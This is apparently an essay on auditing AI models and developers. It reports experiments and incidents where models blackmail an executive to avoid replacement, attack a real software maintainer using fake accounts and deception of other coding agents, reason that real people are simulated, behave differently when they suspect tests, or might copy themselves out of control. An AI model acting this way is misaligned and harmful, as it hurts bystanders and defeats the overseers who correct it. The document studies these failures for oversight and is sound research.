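The Indonesian officials stole less because they knew auditors were coming. An AI model can improve after an audit without knowing that audits exist, because its developer can use the findings in training. When an auditor finds a fault in an answer, the developer gives that answer a low score and adjusts the model to make similar answers less likely. Once a model is in use, it usually stops learning in this way, but it might still behave better in sessions where it expects somebody to check.

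### Training a model against an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues, at Princeton University, trained two AI models together, a "solver" and an "auditor". The solver receives a programming problem and either writes a program or declines. If it writes one, the auditor reads the program and either writes a test that it expects the program to fail or raises no objection. The researchers also ran each program on a set of reliable tests to check whether it was correct. They valued the possible outcomes as follows.

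| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Solver is right, auditor doesn't object | 1.0 |
| Solver is wrong, auditor catches the mistake | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Solver is right, auditor objects | −0.3 |
| Solver is wrong, auditor misses the mistake | −1.0 |

The values in the table describe what the researchers wanted, but the models trained on separate rewards. In each of 80 rounds, a program picked one of eight sets of rewards, used it to train the solver and then the auditor, and measured the results on other problems using the table's values. It then used those results to pick the next round's rewards.

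The rewards have to change because, as in the inspection game, auditors have little reason to check once violations become rare. Suppose the auditor gains 1 for catching a mistake, loses 0.5 for a false alarm and loses 0.1 for every check. If the solver is right with probability p, a check earns the auditor (1 − p) − 0.5p − 0.1, or 0.9 − 1.5p, on average. This is negative when p is above 60%. Past that point, training teaches the auditor to stop checking, the solver is no longer penalized for guessing, and its mistakes can return. Raising the reward for a catch to 3 would keep the auditor checking until the solver was right 83% of the time.

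Agarwal and colleagues measured how often the solver "hallucinated", meaning it submitted a wrong program when it could have declined. With changing rewards, this rate fell from 61.9% of all answers to 28.6%. That was 52% lower than the 59.8% reached by the best of the three comparison methods, which trained both models with one fixed set of rewards. On 400 tasks from a separate benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted 227 wrong programs, 32% fewer than the 336 from a solver trained with a fixed reward for being right.

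Some of this improvement came from the solver declining more often. On the separate benchmark, it was more reliable when it answered but solved fewer tasks overall than the solver trained with the fixed reward. It also scored worse under the values the researchers assigned to each outcome, which makes sense because they valued a wrong program that the auditor catches five times as much as declining.

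The evidence comes from one training run of each method on a small model with 7 billion parameters. Programming is also unusually easy to audit, because running a program shows whether it is correct. No such test can show whether an office agent went beyond what its user authorised. When auditors miss a lot of misconduct, penalising the cases they catch can teach a model to hide its misconduct.

Neither model in this experiment had to anticipate an audit. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an "incentive" only in the sense that training makes a behaviour more likely. The experiment therefore supports using audits in training, but it does not test whether expecting an audit deters a model from violations.

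### The blackmail experiment

The best-known evidence on models that suspect a test comes from a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave AI models control of the email system at a fictional company. Each model would learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement.

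In one version, Claude Opus 4 had instructions to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. In 69 of the 500 runs, it did not decide which. The table shows the results for the other 431 runs.

| What the model concluded | Runs | Share with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario was a test | 324 | 6.5% |
| The scenario was real | 107 | 55.1% |

The difference is large and in the direction one would expect if the model behaved better when watched. But Anthropic didn't decide at random which runs the model would take to be real, so something else that varied between runs, such as how desperate the model made the situation sound in its reasoning, could have affected both whether it judged the run to be real and whether it chose blackmail. Anthropic also warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

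Circlo reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude models' blackmail rate in these tests has been zero since Claude Haiku 4.5. Training may have fixed the problem, or newer models may recognise the scenario, which became famous. A rate of zero is consistent with either explanation.

### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real person or organisation during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had asked the model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations.

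In the worst run, Mythos 5 sent a malicious change to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if AISI had invented them. If it attacked because it believed this, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person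 outside the test. They then let the model continue, this time in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it what it thought of the attack.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still went ahead with the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

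The new information changed what Mythos 5 said about the attack, but its behavior changed only when the researchers added an explicit prohibition. An auditor who had only interviewed the model would have been reassured. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. That result depends somewhat on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

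Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why Mythos 5 so often called the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files too. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like these, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think this was a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model's goal of finishing its task shaped its conclusions.

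It is hard to learn about deterrence from a model's stated beliefs if the model can choose an action first and then describe its situation to fit. In that case, the blackmail experiment can't show whether the model formed its stated belief before it decided what to do.

### Suspecting a simulation and suspecting an audit

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. In each, the model could make progress by attacking someone outside the exercise.

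| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
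| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column makes GPT-5.5's perfect score less impressive, because a model stopped mainly by practical obstacles may attack when there are fewer of them. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement behind the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 came from better values and how much from better recognition of tests. The newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to write that the exercise might be a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs.

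Some kinds of suspicion don't make a model behave better. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, yet it attacked more often than any model except Mythos 5. A model that believes nothing around it is real has less reason for caution because it thinks it can't hurt anyone, whereas one that believes somebody is checking whether it stays within its instructions has more reason. People often call both beliefs evaluation awareness, but an auditor should record them separately because they can push a model's behaviour in opposite directions.

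### How often models recognise tests

Current models commonly recognise tests, but they don't always write this down. Anthropic's researchers used tools to detect what the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, represents. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, the model suspected a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so an auditor with black-box access would have had no sign of it.

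According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, suspicion of being tested also rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with a lot of autonomy and discovering unethical information. These are the scenarios where suspicion does the most damage to an audit. They are rare in ordinary use but common in tests, so encountering one is good evidence of a test.

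Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model stated that it was being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. When UK AISI tested whether Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research, neither did so spontaneously, but UK AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

Tests will probably get harder to hide from AI models. In April 2026, UK AISI put an AI agent into a sealed-off testing environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of its human operators, and pieced together some of the institute's recent research activity (UK AISI, *Updates on AISI's work*).

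### Why good conduct in a test is weak evidence

The blackmail figures can be used to show how a test result improves when only recognition improves. In the 431 runs where Opus 4 reached a verdict, it called the scenario a test 75% of the time and blackmailed in 18.6% of runs overall. Imagine a new version that calls the scenario a test 95% of the time but otherwise acts exactly as before:

0.95 × 6.5% + 0.05 × 55.1% ≈ 8.9%

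The measured blackmail rate has more than halved, and the developer could publish this as progress. In a real company, where the new version had no reason to suspect a test, it would still blackmail about 55% of the time. (This assumes that the model's verdict caused the difference in conduct, which the experiment didn't prove.)

An auditor can partly correct for this by reporting results separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion. If the model misbehaves in 1% of all runs but in 10% of those without suspicion, the 10% is the better guide to ordinary use. The correction depends on detecting suspicion that the model doesn't write down, which requires white-box access and tools that are still unreliable. There may also be too few runs without suspicion. If a model suspects a test in 950 of 1,000 runs and behaves perfectly in the other 50, its rate of misconduct when it suspects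 nothing could still be as high as about 6%, the upper limit given by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

Bad conduct in a suspected test is much more informative than good conduct, even if the model believed nobody could get hurt, because models can mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 was just as ready to call a person simulated when the person was real, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found models treating their situation as a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. If that figure applies to sessions, a company running a million of them would have 7,600 in which an agent working on real systems thought they might be fake. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

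Since the summer, Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It made the change when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain.

### If a model can never rule out an audit

Good behaviour under observation is still useful if the model thinks it might be observed at any time. Similarly, a driver who slows down only for speed cameras drives safely on a road where any lamp post might hide one.

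Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by making them look more like real work, but this ultimately fails for rare and dramatic scenarios. Auditing real work is easier. If a developer keeps the transcripts and an auditor later reviews a secret random selection of them, any session might be audited, and the model has no artificial scenario to recognise. The developer can truthfully tell the model this. Unlike a company that games audits by learning their timing, a model can't tell from anything in its session whether an auditor will later select that session.

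The idea that models behave better when they might be audited should be tested before anyone relies on it. Anthropic's experiment recorded whether Opus 4 called the scenario real or a test, so it doesn't show how a model behaves when it thinks there is a 1% chance of an audit. A model might weigh that chance as Becker's offenders would, or it might ignore anything that doesn't look like a test. Researchers could copy Olken's design by telling the model, in randomly chosen runs, that the chance of an audit is 0%, 1%, 10% or 100%, and comparing the results. This would cost far less than Olken's study of road projects, and they could do thousands of runs. However, the announcement might make the model suspect an experiment.

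In some situations, a later review also wouldn't deter a model that cared about the outcome. If a model had one chance to copy itself out of the company's control, the prospect of being found out the next day might not deter it. It could behave perfectly in 10,000 audited sessions and still take that chance, so the company needs security measures that prevent the copying whether or not the model expects an audit.

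The AISI incident suggests that a model which always suspects an audit may also always suspect a simulation, and then treat real people as part of the simulation. Developers need models to assume both that somebody may check their work and that the consequences may be real.

### What could count as a penalty for a model

A fine deters a company because the company holds money from year to year and wants to keep it, but it isn't obvious what a penalty could take from a model.

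The closest equivalent to a punishment is a low score in training. Suppose an agent in training completes 40% of its tasks honestly, and 70% if it uses passwords that nobody gave it. A completed task scores 1 and a failed one 0. If a run also scores 0 when the auditor catches a stolen password, using stolen passwords scores 0.7 × (1 − d) on average, where d is the detection rate. Honest work averages 0.4, so the auditor has to catch at least 43% of cases before training favours honesty. If a caught run scores −1, catching 18% is enough. This calculation resembles Becker's condition, but the agent doesn't need to know any of the numbers. Nobody scores the agent once it is in use, so low scores can't deter it then unless it cares about how developers will train it or its successors.

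Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training of this kind caused the problem in Mythos 5. If a developer rewards finished tasks and doesn't notice how the model finished them, training may favour models that reason their way to convenient conclusions. The researchers call their evidence indirect because they didn't have the details of Anthropic's training. If they are right, cancelling the reward for any task completed through misconduct should help, without relying on deterrence.

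Shutting down or replacing a model looks more like a punishment, but threatening to do so could make matters worse. In another version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic gave the models no goal that conflicted with the company's and said that the replacement would have the same aims. The only provocation was the threat of replacement, yet Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs. Some other models, including GPT-4.1, almost never did. The executive wasn't replacing the model for misconduct, so the experiment didn't test replacement as a penalty. But it does show that some models acted as if they had something to lose and tried to keep it by harming the person responsible.

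Plain instructions may achieve more than threats. In the original scenario, where Opus 4 had a conflicting goal and faced a threat of replacement, it blackmailed in 96% of runs. Adding a few rules, including one against using people's private affairs as leverage, reduced this to 37%. That rate is still terrible, but the rules lowered it without threatening any penalty.

Removing a model's permissions is useful whether or not the threat of losing them deters it. If an office agent misuses passwords, its developer can block access to them for every copy of the model at once. However, Anthropic found that the prospect of losing autonomy could also lead to harmful behaviour, so it is safer to impose a restriction before the model can read about it.

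For now, the developer is the most dependable target for a penalty. A company expects to exist next year, can work out what a violation would cost it, and decides how to train its models and what access to give them. Penalising the company for its model's misconduct gives it a reason to find out what went wrong, even if no penalty would deter the model.

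## Reporting violations and making sure they are corrected

Finding a violation doesn't stop it. The company that left 50,000 AI agent sessions unscanned will continue to do so until somebody connects the research team's computers to the monitoring software. The auditor can help by writing a report that the company can act on and outsiders can understand. Somebody then has to check whether the fix worked and impose a consequence if it didn't.

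### What the report should contain

A usable report on that company's monitoring policy might contain the following.

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the company scanned every internal agent session from January to June, and reviewed every alert within 24 hours |
| Access | Monitoring and alert logs, the staff rota, computing bills and interviews with two reviewers |
| Method | Compared the whole log with the bills; ran one harmless session to set off an alert; checked the times of all 400 alerts |
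| Serious finding | 50,000 sessions ran without monitoring from May |
| Minor findings | Staff closed 15 alerts unread and reviewed 20 late |
| Not examined | What the agents did in the 50,000 sessions; whether the software raises alerts about the right things |
| Redactions | The research team's name, which doesn't affect any finding |
| Company's reply | 60 alerts closed together were duplicates (the auditor confirmed this for 45) |

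The auditor should grade each finding by how much harm the violation could have caused. A review that came a few hours late probably did little damage, but an agent in one of the unscanned sessions could have done anything without setting off an alert. A reader who saw only a count of "three findings" couldn't tell which were serious.

Without a full list of what the auditor didn't examine, readers of an audit report might assume that monitoring software catches misconduct when the auditor established only that it ran. Auditors may be tempted to shorten this list because it makes their work look incomplete. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York City's rules for audits of hiring software allow an audit to leave out some past data, such as particular periods, but sensibly require public disclosure of the choice.

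The company should get a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to point out factual errors. The auditor can then publish the company's reply next to the findings, which is better than negotiating the wording in private. If the company redacts anything, the auditor can describe what kind of information the company removed and whether the removal was reasonable, as METR did at Anthropic.

### From a finding to a repair

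After the report come a deadline, a repair, a re-test and, if the repair fails, a penalty or restriction.

The deadline should depend on the danger. The company could stop running agents on the unconnected computers the same day, which would delay some research, and then take 30 days to make a permanent repair. Connecting the computers would end the violation, but the company should also scan the 50,000 old sessions in case something went wrong in them. It should also change its systems so that no computer can run an agent until it is connected. Otherwise, the next team to buy computers may repeat the mistake.

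To re-test the repair, the auditor can wait two months and compare the new computing bills with the new log.

A model is harder to re-test, because its developer can train it on the old test. Suppose the office agent that used found passwords in 21 of 200 urgent tasks does so in none of them after retraining. It may have learned to behave well only in those 200 tasks, so the auditor needs new ones. Even if the agent uses no found passwords in 200 new tasks, the auditor can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1.5%, by the rule of three. The auditor should also check whether the retrained model identifies tasks as possible tests more often than before, since that alone could explain the improvement.

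The consequence works best if it takes effect automatically. If the company can't use the unconnected computers for agents until it passes the re-test, it has a strong reason to hurry. If a regulator has to sue over every missed deadline, the company can gain by waiting.

Public auditors often do follow-up audits but can't always force anyone to fix the problems they find. The New York State Comptroller (2024), the state's chief auditor, followed up on an audit of job-training programmes and found that the labour department had carried out four of five recommendations in full and one in part. The Comptroller asked officials to explain within 30 days what they would do about the remaining problems, but they didn't have to answer. City & State (2026) reported that an August 2026 follow-up on New York City's own use of AI found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023.

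The New York City Comptroller went further and called on the city to withhold funds from a business improvement district on 47th Street, after a follow-up audit found that the district hadn't carried out all the earlier recommendations and had new governance problems. The district then signed a contract with the responsible city agency, its first since 2019. The threat to its funding may have been the reason, but a single case can't prove it.

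The main laws on auditing platforms and AI developers are weaker than this. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that gets less than a positive audit opinion has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. X declined to carry out its auditor's recommendations. In Illinois, according to a summary by the law firm Clark Hill, a developer's audit duty ends when it publishes the redacted report. The summary mentions no deadline for fixing the problems the audit found. A developer that keeps breaking its own framework pays a fine only if the Attorney General sues.

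### New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers in New York City to get yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If the software selects 30% of men and 21% of women for interviews, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Employers must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum and doesn't require anyone to fix software that scores badly.

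For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers in late 2023 and spent up to half an hour searching for each employer's documents. Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit report, and only 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the software.

The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% needs no audit, but would need one if it reversed the weights. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see the weights. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because a missing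 audit could mean that an employer broke the law, is exempt or uses no such software.

Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Some auditors' clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost far more, so an employer's lawyer could reasonably conclude that breaking this law was cheaper than obeying it. The researchers couldn't prove that employers were withholding bad audits.

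New York City did little to catch violations of its AI hiring law. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When state auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department reviewed what 32 companies had published and found one problem, but in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

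If all 17 were real violations and included the one the department found, the department detected about 6% of them. This may be partly because it lacked technical expertise and didn't consistently use help from the city's technology office, as Cunningham and Witt note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The Comptroller's comparison is a good way to supervise an inspector, since it resembles the re-checks of auditors' readings in Gujarat. But reading published documents can't show whether an employer that published nothing should have had an audit.

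The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including those to handle complaints better and ask for demonstrations of the software. It also has a new commissioner, more staff and a bigger budget, and in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects it to become more aggressive.

Hiring more inspectors will help less if employers can still decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city could instead require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses hiring software and how much weight it gives the results. Failing to file a declaration would then be an obvious violation, and inspectors could check suspicious declarations against software vendors' customer lists. This would mean more paperwork for employers that use no such software, though the form could be very short.

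### Gender Shades

The best-known example of AI companies fixing a fault after an audit is from 2018. Gender Shades, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three products that classify faces as male or female, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its product as Face++. All three made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent the companies the results without company names in December 2017, and the names became public in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about 190. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The last two columns below give the gap in error rates between the groups on which each product did worst and best.

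| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The three companies in the first audit all improved a lot, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps in 2018 similar to those the three had started with. This suggests that the audit led to the improvements but doesn't prove it, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The figures are also old, and IBM has since left the facial recognition market.

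The repeat test was valuable partly because a company's own re-test may understate its errors. IBM reported that its new version made mistakes on 3.5% of darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only cases where its software reported at least 99% confidence.

The repairs were also narrow. A later US government study of 189 face recognition algorithms tested a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. An auditor who re-tests only the original fault won't notice related faults like this one.

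Gender Shades had several advantages over Local Law 144. The researchers chose which companies to test and published the results themselves, so no company could decide it was exempt or withhold a bad result. Because they named three competitors at once, a company that did nothing would look worse than its rivals. Fixing the fault also made the products more accurate overall, which customers want. An AI developer would have less commercial reason to fix a fault if doing so delayed a release or made its model less useful.

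### Publicity as a deterrent

Publishing a violation can also change the behaviour of companies that nobody has audited. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator, adopted a common rule of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications about any inspection that led to a fine above $40,000 (or $45,000 in some regions). Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared the neighbours of workplaces fined just above the cutoff with the neighbours of those fined just below it. The fined workplaces in both groups had probably behaved about equally badly, so later differences between their neighbours were probably due to the publicity.

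After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace itself by 28% to 48%. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson (2017), an earlier version of the paper, gave an estimate of 40 or more, so the exact number is uncertain. Serious accidents also became less common, which makes it less likely that employers had just got better at hiding violations.

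*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that the press releases worked only in areas with strong labour unions. The most likely explanation is that workers used the bad publicity to demand safer conditions, and employers could ignore those demands where unions were weak. Publicity therefore seems to work only when it reaches people with some power over the company.

AI developers do have such audiences. Their researchers are hard to replace and could leave, and large customers could switch to a competitor. But these people may care less about a skipped safety review than factory workers care about a dangerous saw, because the harm would mostly affect other people.

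The figure of 210 inspections also doesn't apply to frontier developers. Inspectors visit less than 1% of American workplaces a year, so one press release could reach many employers who had hardly thought about inspections. But large frontier developers in Illinois will all expect a yearly audit. A press release about a competitor could still show them that the Attorney General takes a particular kind of violation seriously.

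### Security flaws and candour

Publishing every detail of a finding can cause harm. If an auditor discovers a prompt that gets a model to help with a cyberattack, anyone who reads the prompt in the report can use it until the developer fixes the model.

Security researchers use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company about a flaw and give it time to make repairs before they publish. Gender Shades similarly gave companies about seven weeks' notice before its public release. An auditor of an AI company could immediately publish that it had found a serious flaw, along with the deadline for repairing it, and keep the prompt that triggers it secret until the repair passed a re-test. Setting the publication date for everything else in advance would stop the company from delaying publication by prolonging the repair.

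Sometimes a company misses the deadline, or nobody knows how to repair the flaw. Publishing the prompt would put pressure on the company but also help attackers. It would be safer for a regulator to restrict the affected feature and announce the restriction, which would also put pressure on the company.

Publicity can also make people less candid. Employees may tell an auditor less if they expect their words to be published, and managers may stop commissioning tests that could produce embarrassing results. The employers who paid for bias audits and then kept them private were responding to much the same incentive.

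This is a good reason to keep interview notes and employees' names confidential, but not to keep serious violations secret. One compromise is to copy OSHA's cutoff. The auditor would publish full descriptions of serious violations and of any that the company failed to correct on time, but only the number of minor violations that it did correct on time. The company would then have a reason to correct minor violations quickly, but also to argue that every violation is minor, so the auditor should decide how serious each one is.

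### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

A company often knows about a violation long before an auditor does, and Anthropic knew about its models' break-ins before two of the victims did. A regulator can encourage companies to report their own violations by fining them less if they do.

*Null Compliance* cites the economists Kaplow and Shavell for the idea that companies publish results about themselves only when publishing costs less than withholding. In the earlier example, a company saves $2 million by skipping a safety test but faces an expected fine of $2.4 million (a 20% chance of paying $12 million). A careless manager might skip the test anyway. The table shows the effects of different fines for a company that reports its own violation.

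| Fine for a company that reports itself | Would a violator report itself? | Does skipping the test pay? |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million (no reduction) | No, silence costs $2.4 million on average | No |
| $2.2 million | Yes | No, the fine is more than the $2 million saved |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes, the company can confess and keep the $2 million |

The fine for self-reporting should therefore be lower than the expected cost of staying silent but higher than the gain from the violation. In this example, a fine of $2.2 million makes reporting worthwhile without making the violation profitable. The regulator is also certain to learn of the violation, instead of having a one-in-five chance, and the repair can start sooner. If the company also has to run the missing test, it loses some of what it gained, so the regulator could lower the fine further.

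A company should get a reduced fine for reporting its own violation only if it reports before it learns that an auditor or journalist is investigating. Otherwise it could wait until it was nearly certain to be caught and then claim the lower fine. The reduction also shouldn't replace mandatory reporting. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents, and the penalty for hiding one should be larger than the penalty for the incident itself.

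Reducing a fine gives a company little reason to report a violation when the fine is a small part of what it would lose by reporting. Even cancelling Illinois's $1 million fine would hardly matter to a developer that expected to lose $34 million in sales. New York's employers similarly had more to fear from lawsuits than from the city.

Legislators could protect companies from lawsuits over violations they report themselves. That would probably produce more reports, but it would deprive the people harmed, such as rejected job applicants, of compensation. It seems fairer to reduce only the public fine and to make silence riskier. The Illinois act will help somewhat. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns. In the example, if potential whistleblowers raised the company's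 chance of being caught from 20% to 50%, silence would cost it $6 million on average, so it would be better off reporting itself even if it were fined $5 million for the violation.
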